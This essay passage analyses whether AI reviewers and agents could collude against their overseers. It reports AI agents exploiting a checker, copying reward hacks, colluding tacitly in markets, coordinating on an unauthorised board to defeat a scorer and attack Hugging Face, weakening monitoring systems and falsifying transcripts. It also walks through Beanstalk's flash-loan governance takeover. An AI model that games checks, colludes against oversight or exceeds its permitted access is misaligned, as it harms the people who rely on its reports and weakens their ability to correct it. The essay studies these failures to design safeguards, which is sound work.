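An AI reviewer has no salary and no hope of a job at the developer, so most of the rules that restrain human auditors don't apply to it. But when the hospitals give it a vote on restarting the agent, they still presume that it won't side with the agent against the people who installed them both. That presumption fails if the reviewer recognises the fault and approves the repair anyway, which is a different problem from honestly overlooking the same faults as the agent.

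### Drexler's conditions

Designers needn't rely on this presumption, according to Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote a long report on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025), which adapts part of that report, he treats every AI system as a possible liar and looks for conditions under which collusion would be a losing strategy even for a selfish one. His argument has roughly five steps:

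1. People can use superintelligent abilities without building a single all-purpose agent. Competing models can propose plans, humans can choose among them with AI advice, specialised agents can carry them out, and other systems can monitor the work.
2. No one system in this arrangement has to be trustworthy, provided that the others would expose its deceptions.
3. The others would expose them unless they colluded, and collusion is easy under some conditions and hard under others.
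4. Designers can choose the conditions, because they control what a digital system learns in training and what it sees in use.
5. The conditions that make collusion hard are also good engineering, so developers have reasons to adopt them anyway.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Why a developer might want the harder version anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A few systems | Many systems | Competing proposals improve the answers |
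| A plot that works even if some refuse to join | A plot that fails unless everyone joins | Any one of several critics can reveal a bad answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Proposers and critics have opposed tasks |
| Free communication | A few fixed channels | Fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions with little visibility | A fixed model that keeps no history gives stable results |
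| Shared knowledge of all these circumstances | No such shared knowledge | Each system needs only the information for its own task |

Much of the argument depends on the second row. Under the hospitals' three-of-five rule, two governors who refuse to join a plot can't stop the other three. But a single honest critic can stop one if it can prove the fault in a form anyone can check. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for flaws that are hard to find and easy to confirm, such as a bug that crashes a program on a particular input, and weaker for a plan whose harm would take years to appear.

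The fifth step only partly fits current systems. Drexler was writing about systems that answer separate questions, but developers now also deploy agents that work for hours, keep notes and share files, so they make repeated decisions and can communicate. The conditions can also conflict with good oversight. A reviewer needs memory to notice that an agent has offered the same excuse four times, and a channel to the other reviewers to warn them. Few companies train the most capable models, so a designer who wants twenty reviewers will probably end up with several copies of each model.

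### Bargains without messages

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has long argued that playing AI systems off against one another stops working once they are much smarter than people. Suppose the hospital agent and its AI reviewer were both superintelligent and each had a hidden goal. The agent could commit to sharing its gains from a bad restart with any reviewer that approved it. The reviewer would have a reason to approve if it could tell, from the agent's code or from knowing how such systems reason, that the commitment was genuine. Limits on communication wouldn't prevent this, because the two systems wouldn't need to exchange messages. The hospitals couldn't join the bargain, because they couldn't understand either system well enough to know which commitments were genuine.

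This extends Hofstadter's superrationality from near-copies to systems that merely reason well. The premise is that good reasoners converge on similar methods and can therefore predict one another. Giving the two systems different goals wouldn't prevent the bargain, because they could still divide the gains. Yudkowsky accepts that systems with exactly opposite goals might have reason to betray each other, but doubts that anyone could build such a pair with current training methods.

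Drexler's conditions partly answer this. A reviewer can't bargain with the agent unless it can identify roughly what kind of system the agent is and has some way to benefit later. Both are harder if the reviewer is given only one repair, without its author's name, and keeps no memory of the case. The hospitals can also save a copy of the reviewer, which they couldn't do with a human suspect, and run it on hundreds of altered versions of the same case, some with an obvious fault, to see whether its verdict depends on who seems to have written the repair.

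Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, which is a narrower claim than his critics sometimes assume, so an example of AI systems that could collude doesn't refute him. The hospitals, however, need to know that their own arrangement works, and his argument can't establish that. A reviewer trained on a large part of the internet will know a lot about other AI systems, and nobody can reliably list what it has inferred. Its verdicts in the reruns are also informative only if it can't distinguish the reruns from the real case. Drexler seems to have the stronger argument for reviewers that people can still test in this way, but neither he nor Yudkowsky has direct evidence about systems well beyond that point.

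### A common interest against people

Another objection is that AI systems could collude even without reading one another's code. If several systems each pursue goals that people would not allow, they all gain from weakening human control, even if they are hostile to one another. They can negotiate with one another faster than with people, so they can agree on how to divide the gains before people understand what is happening. Proponents compare this to colonisation, in which hostile empires sometimes cooperated at the expense of the people whose land they took.

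Colonial history supports both sides. Colonial powers also fought one another constantly, and local rulers sometimes gained by allying with one against another, though they seldom ended up better off than if nobody had come. Similarly, if an AI system's goals conflict with human goals, they may conflict just as badly with the goals of other AI systems. The system may prefer a modest reward from people, who are in charge now, to a promise from rival systems that could cheat it after they win.

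The two sides disagree about how independently AI reviewers would decide. Having many reviewers protects people only to the extent that their decisions are independent. Suppose a reviewer would get 10 for reporting a plot and 100 if the plot succeeded, and that one report would stop it. If there are four other reviewers and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting, the plot succeeds with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so joining is worth 41 on average and the reviewer joins. With twenty others, the probability falls to about 1%, joining is worth about 1, and the reviewer reports. But if the twenty are copies that will all choose as it does, joining is worth the full 100, and the reviewer joins.

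The 20% is also an assumption about what the reviewers expect from each other. Each reviewer does best to stay quiet if it expects the others to stay quiet, and to report if it expects somebody else to report. Both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on which one the reviewers expect. Drexler's restrictions on communication and shared knowledge are meant to make it hard for them to coordinate on silence. Yudkowsky's position implies that sufficiently capable systems would do so anyway. People can also influence these expectations by rewarding reports reliably and making sure the AI systems know it.

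### One hundred agents and an unattended alarm

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which AI agents reported one another. The 100 agents, all powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems. They could post on a public board, send private messages, read a library of accepted proofs and file complaints. An automated checker accepted or rejected each proof, and the first accepted proof closed the problem to the other agents. The instructions required genuine proofs and prohibited attempts to get around the checker.

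The agents had solved 37 problems correctly when one of them found a weakness in the checker. Knowledge of it spread through the library and private messages over about 27 minutes, and agents used it to claim the other 34 problems.

| Group | Share of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Exploited the weakness | about 9% |
| Followed the rules at first, then exploited it | about 5% |
| Raised the alarm | about 24% |
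| Never became aware of it | about 62% |

Agents that objected to the cheating outnumbered those that took part 24 to 14, but they still lost. Some warned others, filed reports or suggested repairs to the checker. None could remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and nobody was monitoring the complaints as they came in. One objector stopped working until someone restored the system's integrity, and another left the simulation. Such withdrawals leave fewer honest participants, as when a human governor resigns from a panel in protest.

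Drexler's defector condition therefore depends on whether reports have consequences, as well as on the AI systems. Twenty-four agents reported the cheating, which should have been more than enough to ruin a plot, but nothing happened as a result. The researchers could have suspended any proof that drew enough complaints. With a threshold between 15 and 24, the 14 cheats couldn't have suspended honest work on their own, and the 24 objectors could have suspended false proofs if they had all complained in time. That threshold would have been much harder to choose before the size of each group was known.

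The cheating fits the definition of collusion poorly and looks mostly like imitation under competitive pressure. Some agents did help others by sending them the technique, and every agent that cheated broke a rule it had been given. But the agents were competing for the same problems, so each would have done better if the others had stayed honest, whereas colluding governors on a k-of-n panel need one another's votes. Kumari reports that some agents began honestly, watched false proofs succeed and then treated the checker's behaviour as the real rules.

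The result also complicates the idea that copies of a model will act alike. All 100 agents ran on the same model, yet of those that learned of the weakness, some cheated and the others objected. Their situations differed, because some had just lost a problem and others had seen a warning first. Copies may still choose alike when their situations are identical, such as when two of them review the same repair.

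*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes paying a bounty to an agent that flags suspicious conduct by another, if a human or automated overseer verifies the report. Separate agents could also watch messages and decisions without taking part, solely to detect such conduct. DeepMind's agents raised the alarm without a bounty, so they mainly lacked an overseer who would act. A bounty would also give two agents a reason to stage a violation and share the proceeds, so somebody would have to check that the reported harm was real.

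### Imitation without an invitation

A researcher can separate imitation from agreement only by changing what agents see while keeping their task the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In each experiment, the agents received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Agents cheated if they passed the faulty test in a way the instructions prohibited.

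Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work and see whether an automated check had accepted it. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These agents all used the same OpenAI model, and susceptibility varied a good deal between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result covers only one Anthropic model on one kind of task, and Vaid notes that a different study found an earlier Claude model copied such cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

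Vaid's experiments suggest that agreement between agents does not explain the cheating. When the cheating teammate posted a message recommending its approach, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. By contrast, adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents apparently took acceptance as permission, and the record also showed them a method that worked, so they could have copied it without wanting anything from their teammate.

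In one experiment, Vaid replaced the automated check with an AI reviewer that used the same model as the workers, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is good evidence against a general tendency to side with similar agents. But the reviewer had nothing to gain by approving and no history with the worker, so the result shows only that the model can review honestly under those conditions. The cheats were also probably not hard to recognise.

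172 workers then saw the cheat in the record, almost always labelled as rejected, and 59 of them still cheated. The same model was strict as a reviewer and fairly lax as a worker, which supports Drexler's view that different roles can produce different behaviour. The result also means that rejecting a bad action doesn't contain it if other agents can read the rejected work. For the hospitals, the obvious precaution would be to keep rejected repairs away from other agents, though Vaid leaves testing whether that stops the spread to future research.

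Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After the same single warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled and 82% when it had been accepted. DeepMind's objectors faced the worse case because the checker had accepted the false proofs before they could complain.

### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules could prevent tacit collusion between AI systems running two competing firms. The firms sold the same two products in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In every round, each AI system saw past prices, quantities and profits, then chose its firm's output. The firms could divide the market by each concentrating on a different product. Lin and colleagues had earlier found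 language models doing this without instructions to collude or direct communication.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured market division with two indicators. One was concentration, the sum of the squared market shares for a product. With two firms, it is 0.5 when they split sales equally and 1 when one firm makes all the sales. The other was specialisation, which measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between products (the standard deviation of its output across products divided by the mean). They compared both with the values expected if each firm made its own best choice given the other's output. If that benchmark for concentration were 0.5 and the observed value 0.95, the excess would be 0.45/0.5, or 90%. They graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). An excess above 80% in concentration or 150% in specialisation was enough for a 4, as was a combination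 of somewhat lower values.

There were three conditions, each with 90 runs. One had no rules. In another, the models' instructions banned collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored the market and applied published penalties, starting with a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profits, and finally temporary exclusion.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
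|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean grade when both firms used the same model | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Mean grade when they used models from different companies | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

The written ban had little effect, and the firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The enforced rules reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. Like the auditor's penalty, they worked by making collusion expensive. The program still issued at least one penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, and 427 fines in total.

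The size of the improvement is a little uncertain, because the program penalised firms for high concentration and specialisation, and the researchers then judged success by the same two measures. The firms may have learned to keep those measures low while restricting competition in another way. Total profits fell by 16%, as they would if the firms competed harder, but the fines also reduced profits. An independent measure, such as how much customers paid, would help settle this.

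Pairing models from different companies didn't reduce collusion. Without rules, mixed pairs even had a slightly higher collusion grade, though the difference means little with only three combinations of each kind. This is evidence against relying on different brands to prevent collusion, but it only partly tests Drexler's condition. The firms had different makers but the same job, while Drexler's proposers and critics would have opposed tasks. There were also only two firms, making repeated choices that both could see.

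An economist might call the behaviour collusion in all three conditions. Under the duty-based definition, the firms without rules breached no duty, because their only instruction was to seek profit. The firms under the written ban did breach a duty, and they responded to each other's output, so severe market division in that condition is plausibly tacit collusion. The experiment didn't test whether each firm would have acted differently if it had expected its rival to compete.

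Like Jing's gate, the governor in the successful condition was an ordinary program, not a language model. The experiment therefore shows that an incorruptible enforcer can restrain AI systems, but not whether an AI enforcer would stay incorruptible.

### Coordination outside a laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated during a test that was not designed to study coordination. OpenAI was testing them on hacking problems, some of which were impossible by mistake, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

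This was agreement in a sense that the DeepMind and Vaid results were not. Agents divided up work, assigned tasks to one another and developed conventions for objecting to a plan or stopping it. One agent acted as the main coordinator and sent about 10% of the assignments during its active periods. Investigators randomly sampled the records of 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. That is a lot of influence for one agent, but well short of common control. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others.

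The agents also breached their instructions by joining the attack even though they recognised that it lay outside their assigned tasks. The coordination therefore meets the conditions of dependence and breach. However, the governor was the automated scorer, which the agents were working together to defeat. None of the agents was assigned to approve or check anything, so this wasn't collusion among governors.

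According to Greenblatt (2026), the most common reason agents gave in their reasoning for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A shared interest in passing a test was enough to bring hundreds of agents together, with no sign of a wider plan to take power from people. Their aims are reassuring, but their ability to coordinate is less so, because agents with worse aims could use it too.

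Drexler's list predicts this fairly well, except on the number of agents. The agents were similar, since most of the activity came from a single internal model. They could communicate freely once they had found the board, they acted over several days, and the attack didn't need all of them. But there were more than a thousand, and large numbers were supposed to make collusion harder. When an attack can proceed with whichever agents join, adding more agents only adds potential recruits.

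OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that two agents had each interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken parts of an internal monitoring system during ordinary coding work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes the incidents as separate and reports no agreement between the agents.

### Investigators who need the suspect's help

The Hugging Face investigation also used an AI system as a governor. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was one of the models that had taken part and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they considered a manual analysis completely infeasible in the time available. They hadn't noticed the model lying in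 its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have detected a lie.

Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the model would sabotage the work, though he expects this will probably change with future systems. The more immediate problem was that the AI analysts were often unreliable. Agents had also deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts used as evidence, although all the examples the investigators saw were small and easy to notice. Better falsifications could mislead even an honest AI reviewer.

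Investigators could rely less on any one model by having models from different companies examine the same transcripts, then reading the passages where the models disagree. The Cournot results are a reason not to expect too much from using different companies' models. Planting known misconduct in some of the transcripts would be more informative, because investigators could count how much of it each model reported. Random misses would suggest carelessness, but it would be much more worrying if a model reported other agents' misconduct and regularly missed misconduct by its own copies.

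Even that test would provide little evidence about deliberate alliances between more capable systems, and none of the experiments or incidents here was a test for one. Vaid's reviewer had no stake in its verdict, and DeepMind's agents were rivals. The Cournot firms could earn more by colluding but couldn't discuss how to share the proceeds, and the Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test. No one offered a capable AI reviewer a lasting benefit for approving something dangerous while giving it good reason to believe that people would never find out. Researchers could run a harmless version of that experiment, with a planted fault and a reward that existed only inside the test. Accepting the offer would be clear evidence of dishonesty, but a refusal would be harder to interpret, because a reviewer capable of a secret alliance might also recognise the offer as a test.

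## What is lost when the assumption fails, and what limits the loss

Since nobody can yet rule out such an alliance, a designer also has to plan for the case where the trust assumption is false.

The hospitals' three-of-five rule loses all its protection when a third governor turns dishonest, and the record looks the same as it would after a sound repair. AgentCity's protection also fails all at once, when both the human panel and most of the voting agents are corrupt.

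Other designs lose only speed. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) describes Casper, a scheme for Ethereum's validators that makes a decision final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. If validators with more than a third of the deposits stop voting, nothing new becomes final, but earlier decisions stand.

### Proof of who misbehaved

Some systems can't prevent every violation but leave evidence of who committed it. A system has accountable safety if, after a violation, anyone can prove the guilt of a known minimum number of governors, and the proof never implicates an honest one. *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* (2021) uses that minimum to measure how accountable a system is.

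Suppose there are n = 3f+1 governors and a decision needs a quorum of 2f+1 signatures. If two conflicting decisions both pass, their quorums overlap in at least 2(2f+1) − (3f+1) = f+1 governors, who signed both. An honest governor never signs conflicting decisions, so the signatures are enough to convict those who did. With seven governors, f is 2 and a quorum has five members, so two conflicting decisions expose at least three culprits.

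Voting in several rounds complicates this, because an honest governor may support one repair and later switch to another for good reason. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines several protocols with 3f+1 members and shows that minor details that don't affect security or speed determine whether investigators can prove the guilt of f+1 members or almost none. One protocol leaves full proof if members sign every message, but no proof in a variant where some messages carry only a code that the recipient could also have produced. None of the protocols guarantees proof once more than 2f members are dishonest. With only 2f+1 members and reliable deadlines, no protocol can guarantee proof against more than one culprit.

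The hospital panel has 2f+1 governors, but its main difficulty is that three governors who approve a faulty repair haven't contradicted themselves. They have all signed the same false statement, which they may have believed. The hospitals could require each governor to sign specific claims that an investigator could later disprove, such as "I reran the failed test on these logs and it passed". *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes a similar practice among firms that bid for public contracts. They certify that they haven't consulted their competitors, which makes a later prosecution easier.

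Wrongful refusal is harder to prove, because it often consists of silence, and a silent governor may just have a broken connection. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system can identify who caused a stoppage only if fewer than half its members are dishonest and the network is unreliable less than half the time. In the paper's protocol, members who see no progress blame those they consider responsible. While the network works, a majority never blames an honest member, so anyone a majority blames in more than half of the periods must be guilty. For conflicting decisions, a well-designed protocol can produce proof even if all but two members are dishonest. Penalties therefore work better against wrongful approval than against wrongful refusal.

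Proof deters only governors whom somebody can punish. A Casper validator that casts contradictory votes forfeits its whole deposit, so two conflicting final decisions cost the culprits at least a third of all the money deposited. But Buterin and Griffith point out that validators who have already withdrawn their deposits have no deposit to lose. If they once held more than two-thirds of the total, they could use their old keys to sign an alternative history. Casper therefore holds deposits for about four months after a validator leaves, and relies on users to check the record every month or two. The hospitals could likewise hold back part of an auditor's fee for a year, so that they could still penalize her if she retired the day after a restart.

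Other governors would escape punishment altogether. If a thief signs with stolen keys, as at Ronin, the proof points to the victims. Usually no court can enforce a penalty against a state that breaks a treaty. A developer can replace an AI reviewer that has misbehaved with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* calls this identity persistence, and notes that nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a new one.

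### Beanstalk

In April 2022, someone took control of Beanstalk without stealing a key or bribing anyone. Beanstalk issued a digital currency, the bean, that was meant to stay at one dollar. People who deposited assets with it could vote on proposals, and its software automatically carried out those that passed. An emergency rule allowed a proposal to take effect immediately if it was at least a day old and had two-thirds of the vote.

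gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, reconstructs the attack from the code. The attacker submitted two proposals, one to transfer Beanstalk's funds to the attacker and another to send $250,000 worth of beans to Ukraine's official donation address. A day later, the attacker took out flash loans of more than $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral, because the whole transaction is cancelled unless the borrower repays the money before it ends. Within one transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money, gained more than two-thirds of the votes, used the emergency rule to take the funds, and repaid the loans.

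Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' own statement, puts the theft at about $77 million in assets other than beans. Many accounts give about $182 million. According to *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 28 attacks and incidents at organisations governed by token voting, that was the total damage, and the attacker's profit was about $76 million. The developers destroyed the beans the attacker had taken. Fortune (2022) reported that beans were soon trading at about 6.5 cents.

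The takeover passed every check in the software, because the proposal was registered, old enough and still open, and had the required majority. Anyone could read the proposals during Beanstalk's 24-hour delay, but the decisive votes did not exist yet, so nobody could see that the proposals would pass.

A delay between the vote and its execution would have made the flash loans useless, since the attacker couldn't have repaid them within the same transaction. The attacker would have needed a large sum of their own, or collateral for an ordinary loan, and would have had to leave it at risk after the result of the vote was public. Beanstalk's normal procedure counted votes only after voting had closed, so an attacker couldn't have exploited it with flash loans.

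A one-day delay would also have given people time to react. The transaction was publicly visible for about 30 seconds before it took effect, according to *Blockchain Large Language Models* (2023). A monitoring program might have responded in that time, but a person probably couldn't. The developers could shut off voting and pause the system, but they did so only after the theft.

Two years earlier, in February 2020, researchers had described this danger to Maker, another organisation that issues a digital currency, warning that flash loans made a takeover of its voting system more likely. Three days later, Maker announced a 24-hour delay, as *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) recounts.

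Beanstalk's developers offered to let the unknown attacker keep 10% of the money if the attacker returned the rest, and implied that they wouldn't pursue charges. They also replaced the voting system with a wallet that several community members controlled jointly. Beanstalk's safety then depended on those people's honesty instead of the cost of acquiring votes.

### Delays and vetoes

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* adapts remedies from human institutions without testing them, but it cites a simulation in which penalizing prices above the market average nearly eliminated collusion between simple pricing programs. A hospital panel has no benchmark like the market average for honest votes. The paper calls this the boundary problem, the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation.

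With a delay before execution, the system no longer has to assume that no three governors will approve a faulty repair, only that if they do, somebody will notice in time and be able to stop it. Feichtinger and colleagues describe several cases that tested this second assumption. At Synthetify, a nearly abandoned trading platform, an attacker passed more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to see whether anyone was watching. Nobody was watching, and a malicious proposal then passed unopposed after seven days of voting. At Tornado Cash, voters had time to read a malicious proposal but approved it because it closely resembled an earlier one. At Indexed Finance, a founder raised the alarm and users narrowly voted down an attack.

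Delays also hold up good decisions, so designers add emergency procedures that bypass them. Beanstalk's emergency rule allowed a proposal to do anything, including empty the treasury. An emergency procedure that could only halt or restrict a system would be safer, provided that halting is less dangerous than continuing.

An outsider with a veto can stop a panel whose members have all sold their votes. The design then depends on the outsider not blocking sound decisions out of excessive caution or for money. In the eighteenth-century Polish-Lithuanian parliament, any single deputy could end a session, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so. Feichtinger and colleagues warn of the same danger where a guardian can cancel proposals, because only decisions the guardian tolerates can then pass.

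To quantify the loss for the hospital panel, suppose each governor and each outsider independently misjudges 10% of faulty repairs and 10% of sound ones.

| Rule | Dishonest parties needed to force approval | Dishonest parties needed to force refusal | Faulty repairs approved | Sound repairs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Three of five, and one outsider with a veto | 4 | 1 | 0.09% | 10.8% |
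| Three of five, and two outsiders with vetoes | 5 | 1 | 0.009% | 19.7% |
| Four of six, with the outsider as an ordinary sixth voter | 4 | 3 | 0.13% | 1.6% |

Each veto makes faulty approvals ten times rarer, but the first also makes wrongful refusals more than twelve times as common and allows one dishonest outsider to block every repair. Giving the outsider an ordinary vote and requiring four approvals out of six keeps most of the protection while greatly reducing both problems. This rule has the same effect as letting the governors override the outsider's objection if four of the five agree. A veto is the better choice if a faulty restart would be catastrophic and the hospitals can manage without the agent. All these figures would be worse if the outsider relied on the same report as the others.

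### Drawing lots and hiding votes

Random selection makes it hard for a briber to know whom to pay. Courts choose jurors by lot partly for this reason, and random assignment was part of the reform that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful. If the hospitals draw five governors from a pool of twenty each time someone requests a restart, a developer that has bribed three of the twenty gets all three onto the panel in only 0.9% of draws, whereas three bribes are always enough to control a fixed panel of five.

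The protection weakens with repetition. Over forty requests, the chance that at least one panel includes all three is about 30%, so a developer shouldn't get a new panel just by resubmitting a rejected repair. Random selection also depends on a mostly honest pool. If ten of the twenty are corrupt, half of all panels will have a corrupt majority. The hospitals must therefore trust whoever admits people to the pool and runs the draw.

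Rotating governors prevents long relationships from turning into private arrangements. Regulators rotate staff also because officials who work with one industry for years can adopt its assumptions without noticing. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes rotating the versions of AI overseers for similar reasons. Rotating versions may help against an agent that has learned one reviewer's habits, but not against a developer that supplies every version. New governors also know less about the agent, so rotation may lead to more honest mistakes.

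Secret ballots make bribery harder because voters can't prove how they voted. Britain introduced them for parliamentary elections in 1872, after a long history of bribery and of landlords pressuring tenants. They work less well on small panels. If all five governors approve, the result reveals every vote. A briber can also promise three governors money that will be paid only if the restart goes ahead, and then doesn't need to know how each of them voted.

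Software may also make it easier to buy secret votes. Feichtinger and colleagues discuss "Dark DAOs", programs that could buy votes without leaving a public trace. Researchers have built prototypes, but none were known to be active in 2024. A secret ballot also conflicts with accountable safety, since investigators can't punish governors for votes that nobody can trace. The hospitals could have an official keep the votes sealed and release them only to a court, but they would then have to trust that official.

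### Leniency and whistleblowers

Leniency schemes let the first colluder to confess go free and punish the rest, which gives every colluder a reason to confess before the others do. In the earlier example, a bribe of 30 was worth taking because the auditor had only a 10% chance of paying the penalty of 200. If there is also an independent 20% chance that one of her partners will confess, her chance of punishment rises to 28% and her expected penalty to 56, which is more than the bribe.

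The European Commission fined truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016 for running a cartel. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it revealed the cartel. Leniency can therefore produce evidence from inside a cartel, but this one had already lasted for years, and the case doesn't show how many cartels leniency prevents.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes a 2023 proposal by Banerjee to do something similar with pricing algorithms. The authorities would promise to top up the revenue of the first firm to cut its price, but only if the others retaliated by cutting theirs. In theory, the promise alone makes every firm want to cut its price, so the authorities never have to pay. This resembles the P + ε attack, except that the promise works against the colluders.

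A confession is useful only if somebody can verify it and the authorities keep their promise of immunity. With AI systems, an agent may have learned to collude without in any sense knowing that it is colluding, so it has nothing to confess. Agents could also take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. If a developer can replace an agent with a fresh copy, the agent no longer faces the threat of punishment that makes leniency attractive.

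Whistleblowers need protection from the people they report. A 2019 EU directive requires member states to provide safe reporting channels and to protect people who use them from retaliation. Experience in the United States suggests that paying informants a share of the fines substantially increases the number of good tips. The hospitals could offer the developer's employees both protection and rewards. This would require trusting whoever received the reports to investigate them and to keep names secret, and secrecy is difficult when only five people could have known what was reported.

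An AI informant can easily overwhelm the investigators who check its reports. Suppose 10 of 1,000 approvals involve collusion, and the informant reports 90% of these but also 5% of the honest ones. It would file about 58 reports, of which only nine would be correct. Investigators might soon stop reading them carefully.

### Emergency halts

An emergency halt limits the damage after the other safeguards have failed. Stock exchanges suspend trading after steep falls to give people time to think. Maker's more drastic version let holders of its tokens shut the system down and recover a share of its assets. Any such power rests on the assumptions that the stopped state is safe and that nobody will use the halt for extortion or to harm a rival.

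In the hospital case, any one governor could be allowed to stop the agent for 48 hours, with three votes needed to extend the halt. If each governor could do this once every three months, a dishonest one could stop the agent for at most eight days a year. That is much less than a permanent veto would allow, though still too much if the hospitals have no working substitute for the agent. Three dishonest governors could also refuse to extend a justified halt, which would then end after 48 hours.

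### Who checks the checkers

All these remedies add people or programs that could be corrupt. A watcher might take a bribe to stay quiet, and the person who runs the draw might rig it. Each therefore seems to need a checker, who would need one too. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* says that agents might corrupt the AI overseers that monitor them, and that preventing this requires "governance of the governance layer". By this regress argument, somebody always has to be trusted without a check, so adding checkers only moves the trust elsewhere.

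That is largely true, but moving the trust elsewhere can still help, because some assumptions are safer than others. Suppose the hospitals publish every approved repair a day before the restart, and any one of their forty engineers can stop it by demonstrating a fault. A faulty restart then requires three bad governors and forty engineers who all miss the fault or keep quiet. This assumption is strictly weaker, since the restart is safe whenever the old assumption holds and in some other cases too. The engineers also can't block a sound repair, as long as somebody judges their demonstrations fairly.

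Checks that anyone can repeat require less trust in the people who make them. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the security firm Omniscia, which had audited Beanstalk before the theft, said afterwards that the attacker had exploited code different from the version it examined. The developers disputed Omniscia's account. In principle, anyone with both versions could check whether they differed, without relying on another trusted auditor. Few people can repeat a judgement that an AI agent is safe to restart, so that check still depends on trusting the people who make it.

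An assumption is also safer if people can see it and test it. The hospitals could deliberately publish a harmless fault and time how long the engineers take to object. Synthetify's attacker ran much the same test with the meaningless proposals and learned that nobody was watching, which the platform's owners could have found out first.
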